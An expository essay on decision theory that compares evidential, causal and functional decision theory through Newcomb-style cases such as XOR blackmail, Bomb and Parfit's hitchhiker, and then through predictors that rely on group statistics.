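Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that the tickle defence does not touch. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees perfectly how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor, who has a strong reputation for honesty, sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

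- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay;
- the house has termites, and the agent will refuse.

The agent receives the letter, which explains all this. An EDT agent pays because, conditional on having the letter, paying means that there are no termites, for a loss of $1,000, and refusing means that there are termites, for a loss of $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot remove termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because the output of its function on seeing the letter affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

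Suppose 1,000 houses may have termites and 100 of them do. If every owner would pay, the predictor writes to the 900 owners of sound houses and collects $900,000. If every owner would refuse, it writes to the 100 owners with termites and collects nothing. Either way, 100 houses have termites. The EDT agent pays even if it understands its own motives perfectly, so anyone able to predict it can extract money by sending it good news. The updateless version of EDT refuses to pay because, before any letter arrives, a policy of paying gives no evidence about whether the house has termites.

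CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay for different reasons. A CDT agent with termites will say that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000, whereas an FDT agent will say that the letter would never have come.

### Transparent boxes

The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes comes from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. As before, the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent sees both boxes full.

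CDT and EDT agents begin by conditioning on what they see, which removes all uncertainty about the money. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, so they take both. An FDT agent does not condition on the full box. It intervenes on the output of its function for the input "both boxes full". If the agent would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the sums are:

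One box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it imagines a situation in which it would probably have seen an empty box. It therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see that the million is already there.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in this problem, because it knows that seeing the full box would lead it to take both. Economists usually hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off. An FDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, because it acts as it would have committed to act beforehand.

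### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers it a lift to the city if it promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand the money over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once it is in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent, which already knows that it is safe, would learn from paying only that it is $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee what they will do, they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. An FDT agent compares the two outputs for the input "safe in the city":

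Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

An FDT agent pays the driver. The problem has the same structure as the one with transparent boxes, since the driver provides something worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay, while the most common view is that one should take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording sways people, since one story emphasizes money left on a table and the other a death in the desert, and they conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. Another explanation is that people care about keeping a promise to someone who saved their life. That reason to pay would not depend on prediction, and even a CDT agent could have it.

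### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised the fifth case for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will slowly burn to death anyone who takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right and so had planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so it has no reputation to protect.

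CDT and EDT agents take the bomb as given and pay $100 to avoid it. An FDT agent takes Left. Let D be the amount, in dollars, that the agent would give to avoid this death. Seen from before the prediction, the expected costs of the two policies are:

Right on seeing a bomb: $100

Left on seeing a bomb: 10^−24 × D

An agent with the first policy almost always finds a bomb in the left-hand box and pays, while one with the second almost always finds that box empty and takes it at no cost. The second policy has the lower expected cost unless D is more than 10^26 dollars, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, the expected cost of the second policy is 10^−17 dollars.

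These sums assume that the simulation also saw a bomb. A comment under MacAskill's critique notes that his wording leaves this open. If the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken it, and the agent would find a bomb only after an error. The best policy would then be to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and all three theories would agree. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

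| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT | Where the theories part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke | EDT treats the act as evidence of the lesion |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | EDT treats paying as evidence that there are no termites |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Take one | FDT does not condition on the full box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | FDT does not condition on the rescue |
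| Bomb | Right | Right | Left | FDT does not condition on the bomb |

### Choosing an act known to be worse

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that knows exactly what each action will bring should take the action with the best outcome. The agent in Bomb can see that Left means death and Right costs $100, so it doesn't need to calculate expected utility. An FDT agent still takes Left, knowing that the outcome is worse.

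A commenter replies by comparing this agent to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Losing does not show that she was wrong to bet. The commenter argues that, under the stipulations of Bomb, agents who would take Left almost never meet a bomb. On this view, the predictor's error rate covers a range of ways the story could have gone, and a policy should be judged on how it does in all of them. The commenter adds that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind how agents come to be in it.

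The comparison is imperfect because the gambler placed her bet before the result came in, whereas the agent in Bomb has yet to choose. A gambler who could withdraw her stake after a losing roll certainly would. A defender of FDT can answer that nobody would have offered such a gambler favourable odds. The critic can grant this and still object that the result is already in when the agent chooses.

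*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, makes the same point with a blackmail case. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. An FDT agent refuses because blackmailers rarely target people who refuse. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already been targeted and cannot change that.

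However, FDT agents do not always refuse to pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail case, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. At 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays. If the demand were $1 and exposure still cost $1,000,000, the agent would refuse only if the blackmailer mistakenly targeted fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz accepts that the error rate matters, but his objection requires only one blackmailer reliable enough for an FDT agent to choose ruin over paying $1.

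MacAskill also questions judging a choice by the probabilities the agent had at the start. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By her original probabilities, he argues, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. But a policy can depend on what the agent learns. "Eat whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value at the start than "always eat avocado". In ordinary cases, choosing the best policy in advance leads to the same act as updating on the evidence. The two can lead to different acts when someone else responds to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

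The disagreement over Bomb is therefore about whether outcomes that the agent now knows did not happen should still count in its choice. Once it has seen the bomb, a CDT or EDT agent gives no weight to the outcome in which the box is empty, whereas an FDT agent gives that outcome nearly all the weight, as it would have before the prediction. Both sides can agree that an agent able to bind itself before the predictor ran the simulation should have bound itself to take Left. They disagree about an agent that made no such commitment, and calculation does not settle the disagreement, because each side calculates correctly from its own starting point. Schwarz says of his blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

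Intuitions about Bomb are also hard to interpret. As another comment notes, an agent that reads the note and still means to take Left should suspect that its information about the predictor is false. If the agent values its life at $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor would wrongly plant a bomb for fewer than one in 100,000 agents who would take Left. Hardly anyone could be that sure of the reliability of a dead predictor they never knew, so doubts about the story may explain some of the resistance to taking Left.

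### When two processes compute the same function

FDT's answers depend on which events in the world follow from the agent's decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It computes a different function if people there read the sign as we do, and the same function in a different notation if they read it the opposite way. In his view, nothing in the machines themselves settles which function the foreign one computes. He thinks the same is true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it, so under FDT the agent should one-box on one interpretation and two-box on another.

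A defender can answer that notation makes no difference, because anyone who knows the translation rule can work out either display from the other. But if any translation rule is allowed, far too many processes will match the agent's algorithm. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to have the same structure as that algorithm. If the agent supposed that its function returned a different output, it would then have to suppose a different economy too. The commenter who replied to his critique concedes that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account, and adds that other questions also depend on facts about which computations a system is running. For instance, if an organism's suffering depends on which computations occur in it, something must determine which ones do.

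Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of FDT will require theories of logical counterfactuals and of algorithmic similarity. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of the theory, assumes that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, and concludes that one-boxing must be right. The assumption is reasonable when the problem includes a predictor that runs the agent's own program, but it doesn't help an agent that has to find out what kind of predictor it faces.

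MacAskill also describes a series of intermediate cases. Some physical process makes people inclined to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. Under FDT, the process is like a lesion, so the agent should two-box. Suppose instead that a person examines the process, works out who will one-box, and fills those people's boxes. FDT's answer presumably becomes one-boxing. If we make this person simpler and simpler, the answer must switch back at some point, and it is hard to believe that a tiny physical change could matter so much. A defender of FDT can reply that every theory has sharp switches, since a tiny change in expected value can reverse a choice. This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees, so that the values of the two choices become equal before their order reverses, and an arrow that is either in the graph or missing from it would not allow that.

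Schwarz worries that FDT asks an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows. If FDT one-boxes, then supposing that it two-boxes implies that the second box is empty, that it holds a million, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent needs to answer only the narrower question of how a prediction would change if its own output did. The comparison fits an agent that has not yet worked out its choice, because it doesn't know its output, just as the mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true. It fits less well once the agent has worked out what it will do. Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by supposing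 something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes".

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case for FDT on a version of this argument. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. It would be strange if parents had reason to keep their children from learning the correct theory of rationality.

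Causal decision theorists usually reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories. For example, a predictor could give money only to people who always choose the action that comes first in the alphabet. But choosing alphabetically does badly almost everywhere else, and we have independent reasons to think it irrational. The reply assumes that one-boxing is irrational too, which is the point in dispute.

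Whether FDT agents do better also depends on whom we compare. Suppose 1,000 FDT agents and 1,000 CDT agents each face the transparent boxes, with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time:

| | Second box full | Second box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 990 get $1,000,000 | 10 get $1,000 | $990,010 |
| CDT agents | 10 get $1,001,000 | 990 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

On average, FDT agents receive ninety times as much as CDT agents. Among agents who see a full box, CDT agents receive $1,000 more, and among those who see an empty box, the two groups do equally well. Schwarz thinks comparing agents in the same situation, however they got there, is the better test of a theory of choice. He grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population.

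He also gives a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. He therefore has children, while a CDT agent in his place declines and lives happily.

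One commenter objects that this compares different problems, because the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and no life. That seems right, but the objection also applies to the transparent boxes, where most FDT agents see a full box and most CDT agents see an empty one. Defenders of FDT cannot easily reject the first comparison and rely on the second. Another commenter argues that the father's choice cannot have been the same as the son's, since the father's own existence was not at stake in the same way. Schwarz answers that the son needs only some reason to believe that the choice was the same.

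### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares try to limit comparisons between decision theories to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. A problem is unfair if a predictor scans the agent's brain and fines it for following CDT. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably one-boxes, for whatever reason. They have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

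They admit they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, and other agents may win. The rule depends only on behaviour, yet it is plainly rigged against one agent. A proper comparison would have each agent play against a copy of itself, but nobody has a general method for converting problems in this way.

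In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a counterpart to the standard problem called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon who fills them has tried to detect what the agent would do in the standard problem, and she puts the million in the opaque box only if the agent would two-box there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so those who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000 and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition this is unfair, because it punishes the agent for its behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no important difference between the two problems, since in each the demon favours people with a certain disposition and nothing they do at the boxes changes what is inside.

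Whether the difference matters depends on the theory one already holds. In Newcomb's problem, the demon tried to predict the choice the agent is now making. An FDT agent regards the contents of the box as depending on that choice. A causal decision theorist denies this, and can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends on box contents that she cannot influence. Schwarz concludes that nobody has a neutral definition of fairness under which FDT always does better. MacAskill adds that claiming FDT "appears to be superior" in the standard cases begs the question, since each theory's supporters think their own choice has the higher expected utility.

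A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging their character, and seldom punish trustworthiness. This may well be true, but FDT's success then depends on the agent's surroundings. Schwarz also has another design for such surroundings, a CDT agent that cares about others or is too proud to give in to blackmail. Such an agent cooperates with its twin and refuses to pay without any new theory of choice. A defender of FDT objects that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies, which we need in order to compare theories.

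### Scoring a theory by imposing it on a population

In June 2026, Sjölander proposed a measure that does not depend on any theory's own way of calculating expected utility. Imagine a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow a decision theory d, perhaps through education. The theory's score is the average utility that would result:

Score of d = E[U(d)]

Sjölander uses the measure to support his own proposal, personal decision theory. As he defines them, EDT and CDT agents work with averages for their population. Under personal decision theory, each agent chooses the act it believes would be best for itself in particular. Suppose 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking and the other 40 per cent not smoking, and that each person gets 1 for choosing the act that suits them and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT and knows the averages, everyone smokes and the score is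 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory and judges correctly, the score is 1.

He proves that no theory can score higher than personal decision theory if agents' models are correct and a theory affects people's utility only through their acts. The first condition is very demanding, because a correct model in this sense tells the agent exactly what each act would bring it. An agent that knows this has little need for a decision theory. A bounded agent usually has to rely on what happens to people like itself.

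The measure averages over everyone, including people who will see an empty box and those who will see a full one. If the predictors' forecasts change with the theory the policy-maker imposes, the choices FDT agents make would score highest in all five cases above, with the same exception in Bomb for agents that value their lives at more than 10^26 dollars. A causal decision theorist could accept all these scores, because the policy-maker is asking what to teach people before they meet a predictor, while the causal decision theorist is asking what to do afterwards.

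In Newcomb's problem the second condition fails, because the theory that people follow can affect the forecast as well as their choice. Let c be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows CDT, and e the same probability when everyone follows EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to one-box, the scores are:

CDT: $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000

EDT: (1 − e) × $1,000,000

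CDT scores higher only if c − e is less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Personal decision theory ties with CDT, since both lead to two-boxing. Sjölander assumes that theories leading to the same choice also lead to the same forecasts, so any theory under which everyone one-boxes ties with EDT. He does not score FDT by name, but it would tie with EDT whenever its followers one-box.

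The result depends on what the predictor can observe. If it reads eye movements, body language or neural activity, which may depend on how a person decides, c could be 0.9 and e 0.1. EDT would then score $900,000 and CDT $101,000. If it knows only people's age, sex and education, imposing a theory doesn't change its forecasts, so c equals e and CDT scores $1,000 more.

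## Predictors that know only statistics about the agent

A predictor that knows people's age, sex and education, but nothing about how they reason, can forecast their choices better than chance. It sorts people into groups, finds how often members of each group take one box, and bases its forecasts on those rates. Neal argues that somebody with enough money and few scruples could set up such a predictor today.

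### From group rates to forecasts

The method works because almost any habit is more common in some groups than in others. Philosophy graduate students probably differ from other people in their taste for popcorn and their skill at backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they one-boxed at exactly the average rate. Narrower groups usually allow better forecasts. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor sorts people into 16 groups by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The traits don't have to cause the choice; height may help only because it is related to sex.

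Neal works through a case with just two groups. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| Group | People | Take one box | Take both | How often the predictor forecasts one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 800 | 40 | 760 | 13.9% |
| Smaller | 200 | 110 | 90 | 100% |

The predictor could simply forecast whatever most members of the agent's group choose. It would then correctly predict 73 per cent of the one-boxers (110 out of 150) and 89 per cent of the two-boxers (760 out of 850). But the standard problem requires the same accuracy for both, so the predictor also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger group. Its accuracy is then 77 per cent for both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05 per cent at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

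A predictor that must be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers sometimes has to make strange forecasts. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 per cent take one box, and everyone outside the group takes both. The highest accuracy the predictor can achieve for both types is 94 per cent, which requires it to forecast one-boxing for 94 per cent of the group, although most of the group's members take both boxes.

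The predictor can't find the rates by asking people what they would do, because many would act differently with real money in front of them. Neal's solution is for the predictor to deceive a sample of people. It tells them that it already has a certain accuracy, perhaps bribes others to vouch for it, and watches what the sample chooses. If the rates it finds are too similar to allow the accuracy it claimed, it tries again with a lower figure. Once it can achieve the accuracy it claims, it can run the real problem and tell the truth about its record.

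In a similar experiment in 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices in a series of prisoner's dilemmas and predicted what they would do in a Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, and the stakes were about a dollar. Sixty-five per cent took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule based on the earlier choices that would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because they tested the rule on the same 40 people they had used to choose it.

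Neal doesn't expect anyone to carry out his scheme, and his argument needs only a case we can easily imagine. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* likewise holds that it matters little whether such problems could easily arise, as long as we clearly understand what one would involve.

### What the agent may know about itself

A predictor can have the right overall accuracy and still fail to create a Newcomb problem for a particular agent. Neal's condition (k), that nothing the agent knows about itself changes the accuracy it expects, excludes such cases. If B is everything the agent knows, including private facts about its own deliberation, the condition is:

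P(forecast correct | one-boxing and B) = P(forecast correct | two-boxing and B) = R

The condition fails in a story that Neal takes from Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and her fellow students have just scoffed at somebody for taking a single box, so she can infer that the oracle has predicted two-boxing and that the opaque box is empty. Her problem is almost the same as the version with transparent boxes, in which both EDT and CDT agents take the two boxes.

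The two groups in the table show the same thing with numbers. An agent that doesn't know which group it belongs to can use the overall accuracy of 0.77:

One-boxing: 0.77 × $1,000,000 = $770,000

Two-boxing: 0.23 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $231,000

An EDT agent in this position takes one box. Now suppose it learns that it belongs to the larger group, that 5 per cent of this group one-box, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9 per cent of them at random. The chance of a full box is then 0.139 whatever the agent does:

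One-boxing: 0.139 × $1,000,000 = $139,000

Two-boxing: 0.139 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $140,000

The EDT agent now takes both boxes. If it learned that it was in the smaller group, it would know that the opaque box was full and would also take both. The agent needs the predictor's forecasting rate for this calculation because a group's one-boxing rate can be very different from the forecasting rate, as in the 94 per cent example.

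Condition (k) can hold if the agent doesn't know which group it belongs to, or doesn't know how the group's other members choose. People know their age and height, but few know their brain volume or which variants of a gene they carry. If an agent knows its group but not how the other members choose, its own choice gives it evidence about them. Neal calculates what such an agent should believe if R is 0.7, there are two groups, and it initially considers every rate of one-boxing equally likely. If the groups are the same size, it should expect the forecast to be right with probability 0.7. If they make up 80 and 20 per cent, the probability is 0.72 for a member of the larger group and 0.63 for a member of the smaller.

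Private knowledge is harder to deal with. An agent that had an unusual upbringing, or has just thought of what seems a clever new argument for two-boxing, may suspect that the group's statistics don't apply to it. In another of Neal's calculations, with two groups of equal size, an agent with a trait shared by only one person in five should lower its estimate of the predictor's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.56.

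EDT and CDT can still disagree when condition (k) fails. An EDT agent one-boxes whenever a + b is greater than 1.001, where a and b are the probabilities it assigns to the forecast being right given one-boxing and given two-boxing. If both are 0.56, the sum is 1.12. The sum is above 1.001 in every example for which Neal tabulates these probabilities, including one in which b is only 0.287. EDT and CDT agree once the agent knows enough that its choice gives it almost no further evidence about the forecast.

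### The tickle defence

For an EDT agent, learning its group has the same effect as noticing a craving for cigarettes in the smoking lesion problem. Eells thought that a rational agent would always have evidence of this kind before it acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes his argument, which runs as follows:

1. Something about the agent causes both its choice and the forecast.
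2. If the agent is rational, this cause can affect its choice only by affecting its beliefs and desires.
3. By the time the agent chooses, it knows what its beliefs and desires are.
4. Given that knowledge, the choice says nothing more about the cause, or about what is in the box.

A "metatickle" is an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. An EDT agent with this knowledge will take both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

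Neal rejects the second step. The agents in Newcomb's problem all want money and all believe the same things about the set-up, so one-boxers and two-boxers must reason differently. He gives a matching version of the smoking lesion, in which everybody wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, but the lesion makes people more likely to use a decision rule that recommends smoking. Since everybody wants to smoke, a craving doesn't reveal the lesion in advance. Eells would answer that a lesion cannot affect which rule a rational person uses. But as Neal points out, the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades, and a predictor can exploit whatever makes them choose one rule over another.

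Skyrms raised a different problem, about how the agent comes to know what it will do. Suppose the agent deliberates gradually, growing more confident that it will take whichever option currently looks better, and that its choice becomes weaker evidence about the box's contents as its confidence grows. While undecided, it treats one-boxing as evidence that the box is full and leans towards it. As it becomes nearly sure that it will one-box, that evidence weakens. Once one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by less than 0.001, taking both looks better, and the agent leans back. It can get stuck just short of certainty that it will one-box, whereas CDT clearly recommends taking both boxes.

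Huttegger removes this obstacle by assuming instead that the choice becomes less informative as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent is close to making up its mind. An agent that leans towards one-boxing then keeps learning about its own inclinations until the link between its choice and the box's contents is too weak to matter, and it takes both boxes. Huttegger says that the two theories still conflict when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective. He also leaves out the time and effort that deliberation takes, so a bounded agent that has to choose early may still find its choice informative.

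### One forecast for everybody

Neal thinks that the personal forecast in Newcomb's problem confuses people, and he proposes an impersonal version without one. The predictor finds out what proportion of a population would take one box. If it is more than half, the predictor fills everyone's opaque box, and if it is less than half, it leaves them all empty. Suppose the agent knows that the proportion is either 80 per cent or 20 per cent and considers the two equally likely. If it sees itself as a typical member of the population, its own choice is evidence about the majority:

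P(most one-box | agent one-boxes) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, if the agent takes both boxes, there is an 80 per cent chance that most people do too. Condition (k) therefore holds with R = 0.8, even though the predictor is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. An EDT agent values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

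Neal argues that the objection "why aren't you rich?" fails against two-boxers in this case, because either everyone finds a million or no one does, and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich only because each treats their own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

An evidentialist can answer that this compares people only within a single population. Suppose there are many cities of equal size, half with 80 per cent one-boxers and full boxes, and half with 20 per cent one-boxers and empty boxes. Across all the cities, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live where the boxes are full. Within each city, though, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. An agent that doesn't know which kind of city it lives in can treat its choice as evidence of where it lives,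 but changing that choice won't move it to a different city. The example illustrates the causal argument but won't persuade someone who thinks the agent should act on the evidence it has.

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues for one-boxing by considering the agent's aims. An agent that has decided to take both boxes expects to get only $1,000. Its choice could be justified only by the aim of getting more than it would have got by one-boxing, and the paper denies that this aim is intelligible. A causal decision theorist will disagree, since she thinks choosing involves exactly this comparison between what one gets and what one would have got.

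### Pollock's gene

Pollock held that real agents cannot find plans with the highest expected utility and must instead adopt good plans that they can improve later. His treatment of Newcomb's problem likewise starts from what such an agent can reasonably assume, which is that the predictor has no magical powers and so must be using some property of people that is correlated with how they choose. The agent should ask what that property is before deciding what the correlation means for its choice.

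Neal recounts the story that Pollock uses to make this argument. The predictor looks at a gene with two variants, one common among people who take one box and the other among people who take both. The gene influences people's choices only while they haven't fully worked out the problem. The agent is offered a free genetic test. It would learn from the test that the opaque box is full if it has the one-boxing variant, or empty if it has the other, and in either case it should take both boxes. Pollock concludes that it should take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 to be tested. If the two variants are equally common, informed agents who take both boxes will average $501,000.

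Neal accepts the conclusion but sees a problem with the $501,000. In a true Newcomb problem with a very accurate predictor, an agent that takes both boxes expects only a little more than $1,000. Pollock's informed agents expect far more because the gene doesn't predict the choices of people who have worked out the problem, so condition (k) fails for them. Pollock replies that if some property predicted even their choices, they would not really be choosing. Neal finds this strange, because whether a choice is voluntary can't depend on whether somebody uses its causes to predict it.

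Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, rejects the inference from the tested agent to the untested one. The agent's choice is a symptom of what is in the box before the test, but not after it. He says these are different problems, and an agent can rationally choose differently in them. Insisting that the change makes no difference assumes that only causal information matters, which is the point in dispute.

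This reply is consistent, but it implies that an EDT agent would refuse a free test for the gene, and would even pay to avoid one. Suppose R is 0.8 and taking the test is not itself evidence about the gene. An untested EDT agent values one-boxing at $800,000. If it took the test, it would then take both boxes, which it values beforehand at $501,000. Neal suggests that an EDT agent facing his version of the smoking lesion would pay for the test, but the same calculation implies that it would refuse. A CDT agent regards the test as worthless, since it will take both boxes either way.

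Neal thinks the single-gene example is too simple and that people are right to distrust it. He prefers a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, ancestry and the books they read. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it has seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The agent cannot list everything that might link its choice to the forecast. But whatever the link is, an agent that knew it would do better to take both boxes, so Neal concludes that an agent that doesn't know it should also take both. This is Pollock's argument with thousands of possible causes instead of one, and Ahmed's reply applies to it too.

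### Whether the group's rate depends on the agent's function

An FDT agent has to consider whether the forecast depends on the output of its decision function. One answer is that it does not, because the predictor looks up a rate in a table and never runs or examines the agent's reasoning. Supposing that the function returns "two boxes" instead of "one box" changes nothing in the table. On this reading, the group is like the lesion, and an FDT agent takes both boxes.

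The other answer starts from how the predictor made the table, which was by watching people choose. Some of those people may have been running the same function as the agent. If that function had a different output, they would have chosen differently, and the table would contain different rates. The same could be true of the association between Pollock's gene and one-boxing. If people with one variant tend to follow FDT, that association depends partly on whether FDT prescribes one-boxing.

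Suppose a predictor samples a group and forecasts one-boxing for each member with a probability equal to the fraction of the sample that one-boxed. Suppose also that a fraction f of the sample ran the agent's decision function. Changing the function's output from "two boxes" to "one box" then raises the chance of a full box by f, which is worth f × $1,000,000. One-boxing gives up $1,000, so an FDT agent should one-box if f is greater than 0.001. If the predictor instead forecasts whatever the majority of the sample chose, changing the output matters only if it changes the majority's choice.

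Either answer can therefore be right, depending on the sample. Among people who have never heard of FDT, f is probably zero and the agent should take both boxes, but among people who have studied decision theory, f could easily exceed one in a thousand. However, counting the people who run the same function requires a way to tell whether two people do, and FDT doesn't provide one.

### Whether the predictor knows more than the agent

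Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, asks how much a predictor must know for one-boxing to have the higher conditional expected payoff. He separates an agent into an epistemic system, which works out probabilities, and a decision system, which chooses. The epistemic system is uncertain what the decision system will do. The predictor has at least all of the agent's data and uses it to calculate a probability ω that the agent will one-box. It then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ω, and fills the opaque box if the coin lands heads.

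Hoang proves that the better choice depends on how much the agent expects the predictor's extra data to reduce the predictor's uncertainty about the agent's decision. Two-boxing has the higher expected reward if the agent believes that the predictor knows no more than the agent does, while one-boxing has the higher expected reward if the agent believes that the predictor is almost certain of the decision and correct about it.

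We can find the point where the answer changes from the way the predictor fills the box. Let m be the agent's own probability that it will one-box, and Var(ω) the variance of ω, which measures how far the agent expects the extra data to move the predictor's probability away from m. The chance of a full box is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by:

Var(ω) / (m × (1 − m))

One-boxing has the higher expected reward when this difference is more than 0.001. Suppose m is 0.5. If the predictor has no extra data, ω is also 0.5, the variance is zero, and the agent should take both boxes. If the extra data would move ω to either 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability, the variance is 0.01 and the difference is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. One-boxing is then worth $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000. If the data would move ω only to 0.51 or 0.49, the difference is 0.0004, and two-boxing is better. One-boxing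 becomes better when the data would move ω by more than about 1.6 percentage points, so the predictor has to know only slightly more about the agent's decision than the agent does.

A causal decision theorist can accept this calculation and still take both boxes, because Hoang's expected rewards are EDT's conditional expectations and he deliberately leaves out interventions. An EDT agent can use his result to decide what to learn about a predictor. The result also explains why the agent in Neal's larger group changed its mind. Once that agent knew its group and the predictor's forecasting rate, it had all the predictor's information about its choice.

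Even a predictor with no extra data can defeat an agent in a different problem. Hoang imagines an agent that must take one of n opaque boxes. The predictor knows the agent's probability of taking each box, and puts the prize in the first box for which that probability is at most 1/n. The agent's epistemic system can work out where the prize is, but it must also assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n (90 per cent with ten boxes) to the decision system taking a different box. Hoang concludes that no decision procedure can guarantee always choosing the option with the highest conditional expected reward.

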